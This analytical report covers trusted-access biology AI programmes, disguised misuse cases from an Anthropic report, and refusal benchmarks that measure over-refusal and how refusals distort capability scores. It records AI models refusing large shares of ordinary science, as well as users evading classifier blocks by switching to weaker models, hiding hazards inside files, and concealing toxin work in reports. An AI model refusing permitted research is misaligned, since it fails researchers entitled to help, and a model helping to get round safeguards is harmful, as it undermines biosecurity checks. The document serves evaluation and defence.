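Biosafety committees mostly review work with organisms and genetic material, so a scientist who designs proteins on a computer may have no experiment to submit for months. OpenAI's approved uses include computational biology and bioinformatics. For that kind of work, the named supervisor and OpenAI's own monitoring may be the only checks on what the scientist asks.

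The companies have given wider access for cybersecurity than for biology. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as the Mythos models, so a security team can get fewer restrictions on a cheaper model, and Anthropic promises the same for future models. It had earlier extended Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. One plausible reason is that wide access helps defenders sooner in cybersecurity, because they can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, while a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to reach anyone.

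### Private companies as gatekeepers

These arrangements let a few companies decide which scientists may use some of the most capable research tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access terms describe no way to appeal a decision. A rejected laboratory might never learn whether the problem was its biosafety record or a badly completed form, and outsiders cannot check whether the company treats similar applicants alike.

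Anthropic may also have to decide whether to give its best biology model to companies that compete with its own drug programmes. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, intends to do preclinical drug work and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. So far the conflict is only potential, and it will be smaller if Anthropic keeps to its stated plan of working in areas that traditional drug companies find financially unattractive.

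The companies can reply that someone has to decide, and that they are the ones who can see how customers use the models and shut off an account the same day. They have also involved governments. Anthropic set up its life-science access with US officials, and OpenAI says it briefed the White House and several federal agencies on Rosalind Biodefense (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). But a briefing is much less than a review. Government approval also creates a political risk for foreign laboratories, as the export controls on Mythos 5 did.

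Companies that make DNA to order are a comparable case in biology, since they can check customers as well as the sequences requested. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter, described by Hindustan Times, asking the US government to make such screening compulsory. They evidently think that private companies can sensibly check customers in biology, but that the law should require every seller to do so. They could apply the same reasoning to their own products, for which each company currently sets its own rules. Shared criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of the gatekeeping objection without giving more people access to dangerous information.

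### Laboratories that are left out

A large pharmaceutical company already has staff who manage security, contracts and insider risk. A biotech start-up with three scientists probably doesn't, so one of them would have to monitor the other two. Independent researchers are in a worse position, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes are written for organisations and neither company describes a route for someone working alone, however good their record.

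Access also depends on location. OpenAI's general access programme for GPT-Rosalind took only US customers until September, although Rosalind Biodefense had been open to qualified applicants elsewhere since late May. Anthropic doesn't offer its services at all in some countries. These restrictions mostly exclude people doing nothing alarming. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential, and a rule based on geography blocks them all.

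Access has widened since the spring. GPT-Rosalind is now available to eligible organisations worldwide, and Rosalind Biodefense pays for access for small teams that could not afford it. OpenAI also offers everyone a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. That may be all a small laboratory needs to read papers or analyse routine data.

A free subscription would not help with the high-risk questions that public chatbots refuse. A university virologist could get free access to Claude in August and still find that Fable would not discuss her work. The free offers make AI cheaper for scientists generally, but a small virology group that wants dual-use answers still has to pass the same kind of institutional check as a large one. The strongest defence of that rule is that a small group can do as much damage as a large one. The UK lab might offer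 a better solution if it could vouch for smaller groups and supervise their use, since a three-person company would then not need its own security department.

### Trusted people who misuse their access

Vetting can also fail because a person with real credentials wants to do harm, or works for an institution that does. The most detailed public evidence relevant to this danger is five biology cases in Anthropic's September report. None involved a vetted customer. The users hid their locations, which were in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and they used ordinary Claude models, not Fable or Mythos.

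In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and it banned the associated accounts. The platform's operator returned within days and increasingly sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

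Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its more capable models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers did not stop a third user, who had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The proposal was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

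The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were working on new compounds that might become either painkillers or poisons. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme.

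Anthropic does not claim that any of the five meant harm. It describes them as working scientists and withheld their names because publicity could endanger them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that uncertainty about their aims was part of the reason. Some of them could probably have passed a check limited to whether a real scientist at a real institution was doing research that fitted the institution's mission. Anthropic was worried by the combination of the research, the institutions behind it and the effort to hide.

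Even an honest answer about purpose may not be enough. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI company that interviewed one of those researchers might have found nothing wrong, because the researcher would have been telling the truth as he knew it.

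The five cases are therefore good evidence that credentials don't establish the purpose of someone's research. They are of little use for estimating how often vetted people misuse access, because a verification programme would have rejected these users for their location before anyone considered their research. The report contains no misuse of Mythos by a biologist, but that means little because the report covers activity disrupted up to August 2026, when Anthropic had only just enrolled its first life scientists.

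The report itself also warrants some caution, because Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, removed the details that would let outsiders check its judgement, and sells the kind of trusted access that it recommends as the solution. Business Standard notes that the biological findings met some scepticism. Withholding the details was probably right, given the risk to the scientists, but it means readers have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation.

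Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The venom and toxin cases partly support this, since a classifier reading only the text could not have told a painkiller project from a poison project. But they are also a reason not to rely on vetting alone. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it wants to keep filtering the highest-risk content and to retain enough data to spot misuse by approved customers.

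Those additional checks matter because a model may help vetted biologists most, since they know which questions to ask and can test the answers in a laboratory. A malicious insider's requests would also look much like the laboratory's approved work, so someone reviewing the logs would need to know what the laboratory is supposed to be working on to notice a problem.

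## How refusals on scientific questions are measured

The simplest way to measure the strictness of a model's safeguards is to send it a fixed list of questions and count the refusals. In 2026 three groups of researchers did this for biology, testing models with ordinary public access. Their scores for the same model sometimes differ widely, because the groups chose different questions and disagree about which ones a model should refuse.

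### The three benchmarks

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, produced the largest set of prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. It sorts them into three groups according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Topics | Public users | Verified researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
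| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous subjects, such as evading checks on DNA orders | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods of engineering viruses and measuring them in a sample | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Answer | Answer |

A question about poor yields from a virus culture, like the vaccine researcher's, would probably belong in the dual-use set.

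Marshall and colleagues put each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, without tools or follow-up questions. They counted a request blocked by the provider's system as a refusal. Otherwise, they used a vote by three small language models to decide whether the answer contained the specific information the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but general information on a related subject counted as a refusal. Under this rule, a safe completion that leaves out the operational detail would normally count as a refusal, which seems right for a hazardous prompt.

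Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 prompts in the two hazardous sets. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, all refused fewer than half. Strictness also varied within companies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, refused 41.1% of the hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%.

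The most dangerous set includes 12 prompts on a theme that Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered all 12, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half. A model with a high average refusal rate can therefore still have safeguards that barely work on an entire subject.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes most wrong refusals to judgement calls on harmless questions close to dangerous ones. This is largely true of Sonnet 4.6, since 23 of the 33 benign prompts it usually refused were like this. But the other ten were about ordinary biology, including three of the six on protein engineering.

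*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the second benchmark, covers only protein design. It has 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human growth-factor receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. If a model refuses only the toxin version, the target is almost certainly the reason.

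Weidener and colleagues gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. Three language models graded each answer on a five-step scale from full compliance to no response, and none graded answers from its own company's models. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Refusal rates varied widely even on the benign tasks, with some models refusing none and Kimi refusing 91.5%.

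The prompts in both of these benchmarks state the subject openly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools and files, can find a hidden danger. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. In one invented task, the user asks for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and the agent must analyse the sequence to discover that the protein is toxic.

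They ran these tasks in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that gives it tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. In nearly every configuration, the agent refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more concealed hazards (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request triggers most refusals, regardless of the underlying biology.

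The test's design exaggerates this pattern, because the routine tasks often contained alarming words such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid them. The result is good evidence that a filter that checks only the request will miss a danger inside a file. It doesn't show that openly dangerous requests get through more easily than harmless ones. On the other two benchmarks, the models generally refused hazardous prompts more often than benign ones.

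Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards this way, compared with 13% when they carried out the tasks. The improvement is small, and it is based on few cases because the providers' filters blocked many of the tasks before the agents could examine them.

### Why refusing more can mean discriminating less

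A model that refuses every question will get a perfect score for refusing hazardous ones. Youden's *J*, a measure from medical testing, corrects for this by subtracting the rate of false refusals from the rate of correct ones:

*J* = share of hazardous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every hazardous request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, whether it refuses 5% of them or 95%. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than hazardous ones, as most configurations did in the test with concealed hazards.

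Suppose two invented models each receive 100 hazardous and 100 harmless requests.

| | Hazardous refused | Harmless refused | All requests refused | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 77.5% | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 |
| Model B | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |

Model A refuses far more often and stops more hazardous requests, but it is much worse at telling the two kinds apart.

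Someone could still reasonably prefer Model A, because *J* gives the two rates equal weight and a single answer that helped cause a pandemic would be worse than a great many refusals of harmless requests. *J* also doesn't account for how rare hazardous requests are. In the earlier classifier example, with 20 hazardous requests among 10,000 biology requests, Model A would stop three more hazardous requests than Model B but refuse about 5,500 more harmless ones.

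Weidener and colleagues calculated *J* by treating their dual-use prompts as hazardous and their benign prompts as harmless. The second-to-last column includes the borderline prompts.

| Model | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | All prompts refused | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32.3% | 74.6% | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
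| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 0.038 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts of the 19 models, yet hardly distinguished a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but had the highest *J*.

Weidener and colleagues call the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 a regression because refusals of benign tasks more than doubled and *J* fell by 65%. These figures show a clear disadvantage for researchers, but the change may also have had a benefit that the study could not have detected. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the benchmark could not show an improvement on those prompts, and Weidener and colleagues did not test whether the newer safeguards were harder to get round.

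The ranking also depends heavily on which prompts count as hazardous. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 more prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful and that any model should refuse. When these replaced the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* rose from 0.132 to 0.922, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from second place to fifth. Gemini therefore looks poor or excellent depending on whether one thinks it should have refused the dual-use design tasks.

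The choice of harmless questions matters just as much. The *J* calculated from Opus 4.7's BioTIER results is about 0.74, more than three times its RefusalBench score. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign tasks but no more than about 2% of BioTIER's benign prompts. The two benchmarks score answers differently, but the gap is probably mainly because BioTIER's benign prompts tend to be short and conceptual, whereas RefusalBench asks for detailed design protocols. A biology teacher choosing a model would learn more from BioTIER, and a protein engineer from RefusalBench.

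### Refusals follow the access path

In RefusalBench, the best predictor of a refusal was the model's provider. After Weidener and colleagues adjusted for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) were about 21 times as high with Anthropic as with the other providers. They tested only four Anthropic models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. The gap was widest on borderline prompts, where Anthropic's models refused 93.1% and the others 16.5%. They found no clear difference between American and Asian models, but they tested too few models to rule out a moderate one.

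Weidener and colleagues think this reflects the access path (everything between the user and the model's weights), not necessarily the weights themselves. They point out that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy". The shared code is weaker evidence than it looks, because their scoring rules assign it automatically whenever a provider's filter blocks a request.

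Their test of different system prompts is more persuasive. In the main study, every model had the same neutral instruction to be a helpful research assistant. They then gave 36 of the prompts to five models under four other conditions, with these refusal rates:

| Model | No system prompt | Model told it is a careful senior researcher | User described as a credentialed researcher | Model told to refuse when in doubt |
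| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

With a three-sentence instruction, Amazon Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing most of the prompts. The Claude models hardly changed. They refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in all four conditions, as one would expect if a classifier outside the model made most of the decisions. Wintermute and colleagues counted refusals by the filter and by the model separately, and found a similar pattern at OpenAI. The company's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks they gave to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%.

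There was no sign that unverified credentials reduced Claude's refusals of honest users. Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign tasks when the system prompt included the credentials, up from 41.7% with no system prompt. Those rates come from only 12 prompts and their margins of error overlap, so the increase may be due to chance.

If a model follows its system prompt as closely as Nova Pro does, the refusal rate an evaluator measures may not apply to a developer's app, because the developer will have written a different prompt.

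### The right score depends on the user

Weidener and colleagues score a model as correct when it refuses to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Wintermute and colleagues include almost the same task among their routine ones, asking the agent to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which is similar to published work on antivenoms. A model that refused both tasks would gain credit on the first benchmark and lose it on the second.

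Both groups have a reasonable case. Something that binds to a toxin is more likely to protect people than to hurt them, but a company may prefer not to give strangers detailed help with dangerous toxins. Weidener and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether such refusals are justified without experts to judge each prompt. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a consumer chatbot and a service for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

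Marshall and colleagues build that distinction into BioTIER, so the same overall refusal score means different things for public and trusted-access versions of a model. They think verified researchers with institutional oversight should get answers to the 149 dual-use prompts. An ideal trusted-access version would therefore refuse only the other 249 of the 398 hazardous prompts, or 62.6%. A public version with that score would answer more than a third of the prompts it should refuse, and it would rank below GPT-5, which refused 73.4%.

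The total also doesn't show which prompts the model refused. A version that refused all 149 dual-use prompts but only 100 from the most dangerous set would also score 62.6%. It would be useless to a virologist with dual-use questions, yet it would still answer most of the questions that nobody should get help with. Anyone testing a trusted-access version therefore has to report refusal rates for the two hazardous sets separately.

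The ideal is itself debatable, because Marshall and colleagues suggest that companies could keep restrictions on select agents, the pathogens and toxins on official control lists, even for verified researchers. Of the 149 dual-use prompts, 92 involve such agents. A trusted-access version that still refused those 92 would refuse 341 of the 398 hazardous prompts, or 85.7%. Whether it answered the vaccine researcher's question might then depend on which virus she was growing.

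*J* changes with the user in the same way. A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of the prompts in both hazardous sets and 10% of the benign ones would have a *J* of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 for the public, which is very good. For a verified virologist, the dual-use prompts are counted with the benign ones, because the model should answer them. The model would then wrongly refuse about 156 of the 293 prompts it should answer, or 53%, and its *J* would drop to 0.95 − 0.53 = 0.42 although its behaviour is the same.

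The three groups' results show what a scientist with an ordinary account will encounter. None of the groups tested a trusted-access version, and nobody has published comparable figures for Mythos or GPT-Rosalind.

### Scores that change after release

Marshall and colleagues tested most of the leading models in May 2026. They retested four of them on 2 July with the same prompts and grading, and found that three had changed a great deal.

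| Model | Hazardous prompts refused in May | Hazardous prompts refused in July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a block outside the model. By July almost all of them did, so Google had probably added a filter or made an existing one much stricter. Gemini became much stricter about hazardous questions, but its results on benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points.

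SecureBio has since begun running the benchmark regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Its *J* rose from about 0.36 to about 0.56 in that week. Over about a month in the same period, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks outside the model, so the companies had apparently adjusted their filters.

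Refusals of benign prompts fell by about 31% in Opus 5.5, which gives some independent support to Anthropic's claim that it has been reducing false positives. Anthropic reported a 40% fall in biology blocks for Fable 5.2, but the two figures need not match because they describe different models and different questions.

But Opus 5.5 had refused so many benign prompts before the change that it still refused 43% of them afterward, compared with 24% for the worst model in the original study. SecureBio had concluded from that study that few general-access models refused much legitimate science, but by October one of Anthropic's main public models did.

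*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), on the blog bede.im, gives a small example from September of what this was like for users. Two researchers asked several models one routine question, about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples so that the microbes in them are easier to study. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and the researcher who knew the subject best scored their reports between 60% and 85%.

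Companies normally publish safeguard results when they release a model, and those results can be out of date within weeks. A refusal score therefore needs the test date as well as the model name. Comparing one company's May result with another's July result could reverse their ranking, as it would for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How reliable the scores are

All three groups used language models to judge whether many of the answers were refusals. Marshall and colleagues report that their three judges agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. In RefusalBench, the judges disagreed seriously about 257 of 12,684 answers, and all but one of these disagreements were about the type of refusal.

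Agreement between judges was a poor guide when one judge malfunctioned. For the test of system prompts, Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their judges. One replacement labelled 58% of the answers it assessed as "non-responsive", but the team found that these answers were long and technical. When all three judges disagreed, the strictest label won, so the faulty judge could decide the result. DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of the prompts without a system prompt. When the researchers stopped counting "non-responsive" answers as refusals, the figure fell to 15.0%. They discovered the problem only by reading the answers, and they disclosed it.

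The paper also uses two definitions of a refusal. Its methods section defines the main measure as direct refusals plus non-responses, but its published rates combine direct refusals with indirect ones, in which the model changes the subject or does a narrower task. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31.0% under the first definition and 42.1% under the second. The Claude models' rates are the same under both because they refused all of these prompts directly.

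Counting only refusals and full answers also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly answered 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, usually adding caveats or leaving out something important. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench often did the same. Such an answer might be a safe completion or a dangerous protocol with a warning at the top, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet checked which. Refusals also distort tests of what a model knows, so SecureBio corrects some capability scores for them.

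BioTIER and RefusalBench both test models with single questions. Real users can rephrase a question, ask follow-ups or switch to another language, and Marshall and colleagues tested none of this. The scores may therefore overstate how well a model protects against a persistent user. They may also understate the trouble that refusals cause honest researchers, because a single refusal can stop a long automated task.

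The researchers' own interests are another reason to interpret the results carefully. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, alongside philanthropic funders. SecureBio says the funders had no part in the design or analysis and did not review the paper before submission. Five employees of the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote the RefusalBench paper, which presents the benchmark as a guide for scientists choosing a model to run automated protein-design work.

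Half of the 16 people who wrote the BioSecBench-Refusal paper belong to two biotechnology companies, LatchBio and American Wetware. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the lead researchers, on using frontier AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". People who need these models for their work have a reason to want fewer refusals. This may have influenced their choice of routine tasks full of alarming words, though it doesn't make their measurements wrong.

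RefusalBench is the easiest for outsiders to check, because Weidener and colleagues published its 141 main prompts and their code. SecureBio shares BioTIER with approved evaluators, and Wintermute and colleagues have published only two of their 107 tasks. Keeping hazardous prompts secret is sensible, and it also makes it harder for companies to train their models on the test. But readers then have to trust each group's judgement about what is hazardous.

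### What one strict model can achieve

If one model refuses a question, a person can ask another. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. A prompt counted as answered if the model refused it in no more than six of ten attempts. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, or 97.5%. All 52 models refused the remaining ten prompts.

The leading closed models disclosed less. Marshall and colleagues combined the July results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.8, and found that about 60% of the hazardous prompts got an answer from at least one of the four. Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total, because every prompt it answered also got an answer from at least one of the other three.

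These figures are an upper limit on the dangerous help available, because the judges checked whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, but not whether it was correct. DeepSeek-V3.1 is well behind the best models, and someone who followed its advice on a difficult experiment might fail. Refusals by the strongest models still matter for any task that weaker models can't do well.

That protection may not last long for any particular task. SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed ones, and newer open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts. If the gap stays that small, strict safeguards at one company mostly delay misuse. Honest researchers can also switch models as easily as people who intend harm, and a virologist who gets tired of refusals may take her work to a company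 that does much less to spot misuse.

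## What a refusal does to a capability score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can match specialists in molecular biology. She gives it 100 questions through an ordinary account. The model refuses 55 and gets 30 of the other 45 right, and human experts averaged 40% on the same test. If she counts refusals as wrong answers, the model did worse than the experts. If she leaves them out, it did much better. (These numbers are invented.)

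Let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses and *a* its accuracy on those it answers. Here *r* is 0.55 and *a* is 30/45, or 0.67.

| What the evaluator does with refusals | Formula | Result | Compared with the experts' 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts them as wrong | (1 − *r*)*a* | 30% | Below |
| Leaves them out | *a* | 67% | Above |
| Allows for every possibility | (1 − *r*)*a* to (1 − *r*)*a* + *r* | 30% to 85% | Could be either |

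The three rules differ only in what they assume about the refused questions. If the model would have got a share *b* of those right, its true score is (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*. Counting refusals as wrong sets *b* to 0, and leaving them out sets *b* equal to *a*. The test results contain no information about *b*, so the evaluator can be certain only of the range, which is always as wide as the refusal rate. Asking 1,000 questions instead of 100 would reduce random error but would not narrow the range if the model still refused 55% of them.

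Sometimes an evaluator can reasonably rule out part of the range. To reach 40%, the model in the example needs to answer only 10 of the 55 refused questions correctly. If every question had four options, random guessing would get about 14 of them right, so the model would very probably beat the experts. On open-ended questions, guessing would get almost none right, so the evaluator would need some other reason to think the model knew the refused subjects.

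The 30% figure correctly measures the share of the test that this user got right answers to. Mistaking it for a measure of what the model knows is especially harmful in biosecurity, where people use low scores as evidence of safety. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) argues that a poor benchmark result is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of real laboratory work. Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers scores and so gives false reassurance. The paper also notes that companies may have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to insist that they state how they scored refusals.

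### Why leaving refusals out is also biased

An evaluator who drops the refused questions assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. But safeguards select questions by subject, and a model's accuracy usually varies by subject too. The 45 answers in the example might break down like this:

| Subject | Questions | Answered | Correct | Accuracy on answered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
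| Routine laboratory methods | 50 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Virology | 50 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 30 | 67% |

The 67% is almost entirely a score for routine methods. If the model were as accurate on the refused questions in each subject as on those it answered, it would get 7 more right in routine methods and 18 more in virology, and its overall score would be 55%. Refusals can also make the score too low. A classifier that is sensitive to alarming words may block easy textbook questions about famous pathogens and let through obscure ones that the model gets wrong.

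Adjusting by subject helps, but in this example the virology estimate depends on only five answers. Those answers may also be to the mildest virology questions on the test, and adjusting by subject cannot correct for that.

When two models refuse different questions, their scores in effect come from different tests. An evaluator can compare the models fairly by using only the questions both answered, but these are usually the least dangerous ones, which matter least for a risk assessment.

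### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

SecureBio encountered this problem when it assessed GPT-5.5 for OpenAI before release. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it had access to two checkpoints (versions of the model saved during development). The API's biology filter was off, but the model itself could still refuse. SecureBio gave the later checkpoint four written tests. On three of them, other models did better on the questions they answered but refused many more questions than the checkpoint did.

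| Test | Later GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Models with higher accuracy on the questions they answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology methods | 56.2%, no refusals | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Work with high-concern human pathogens | 64.7%, refused 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
| Rare expert knowledge of biology | 53.2%, refused 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (each refused about 16%) |

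On the molecular biology test, whether Opus 4 or the GPT-5.5 checkpoint ranks higher depends on how refusals are scored. Opus 4 answered fewer than half the questions, so it scores below 50% if refusals count as wrong. If they are excluded, it beats the checkpoint's 56.2%. If it had answered every refused question correctly, it would have scored above 78%. SecureBio ranks the checkpoint above every model that answered more than half the test, which is a sensible description of the result but doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 knows more molecular biology than Opus 4.

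Smaller refusal rates can also change a ranking. GPT-5.4 was right on 57.2% of the expert-knowledge questions it answered. Counting its refusals as wrong lowers its score to about 48%, below the checkpoint's.

The models' refusal rates may differ partly because evaluators had different kinds of access to them. When SecureBio compared how often the models refused hazardous prompts, GPT-5.4's figure included blocks by safety classifiers, but those classifiers were off for the checkpoint. A company that turns off its filters for an evaluation will get a more complete capability score than a competitor whose model the evaluator tests through an ordinary account.

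The fourth test, on practical virology, is the easiest to interpret because the checkpoint refused nothing. It scored 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who took the test. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with internet access. The checkpoint would have scored about 22%, slightly below the average expert, if it had refused 58% of the questions at random and the evaluator had counted those refusals as wrong answers.

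SecureBio uses fainter colours on its charts for results with more than 25% refusals, and on the pathogen test it adds a warning sign when a model refused more than 90% of the questions. Readers can see from these markings which scores to distrust, but not whether those scores are too high or too low.

### When a weaker model answers the refused questions

With fallback, such as Fable's, the evaluator may get 100 answers and see no refusals at all. The score is then a mixture of two models' abilities. If a share *f* of the questions goes to the weaker model, which gets a share *w* of them right, and the stronger model gets a share *s* of the rest right, the result is:

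score = *fw* + (1 − *f*)*s*

Suppose the 55 blocked questions in the example go to a weaker model that gets 22 of them right. The score is then 52%, which measures neither model. If the company later switches to a better fallback model that gets 33 right, the score rises to 63% even though the stronger model hasn't changed.

Fallback to a weaker model also hides improvements between generations of models. Suppose each model is about as accurate on flagged questions as on unflagged ones. The measured gap between the product and the weaker model is then (1 − *f*)(*s* − *w*), where *f* is the share of questions that fall back, and *s* and *w* are the accuracies of the stronger and weaker models. If the stronger model is 30 points better but 90% of the questions fall back, the evaluator will measure a gap of 3 points and may conclude that the new model is barely better.

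An evaluator who knows which model wrote each answer can set the fallback answers aside and calculate the same range as for refusals. In the example, that again gives 30% to 85% for the stronger model. She can't do this if her script saves only the text of the answers.

### Refusals in long tasks

Refusals lower a capability score more when a model works as an agent. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline ends the whole run. If an agent has a 5% chance of refusing at each of ten steps, and the refusals are independent, about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰) reach the end. If the agent also does each attempted step correctly 90% of the time, it would complete about 35% of runs correctly without refusals and 21% with them.

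The 60% depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the agent always refuses the same 5% of projects and never refuses the others, 95% of runs finish. The evaluator's software also affects the result. Restarting each refused step once would raise the 60% to about 97.5% if the second attempt were independent of the first. Evaluators who publish a completion rate therefore need to state how their software handled refusals.

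The best real example is SecureBio's *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents can use specialised biological AI tools in a dual-use project to redesign a viral protein. The agent plans the project and then carries out eight tasks, including finding the protein's structure, choosing a design tool and ranking candidate designs. Cai and colleagues ran each task ten times and gave the agent any correct answers it needed from earlier steps. A refusal on one task therefore did not stop the agent from attempting the next, whereas in a real pipeline it would.

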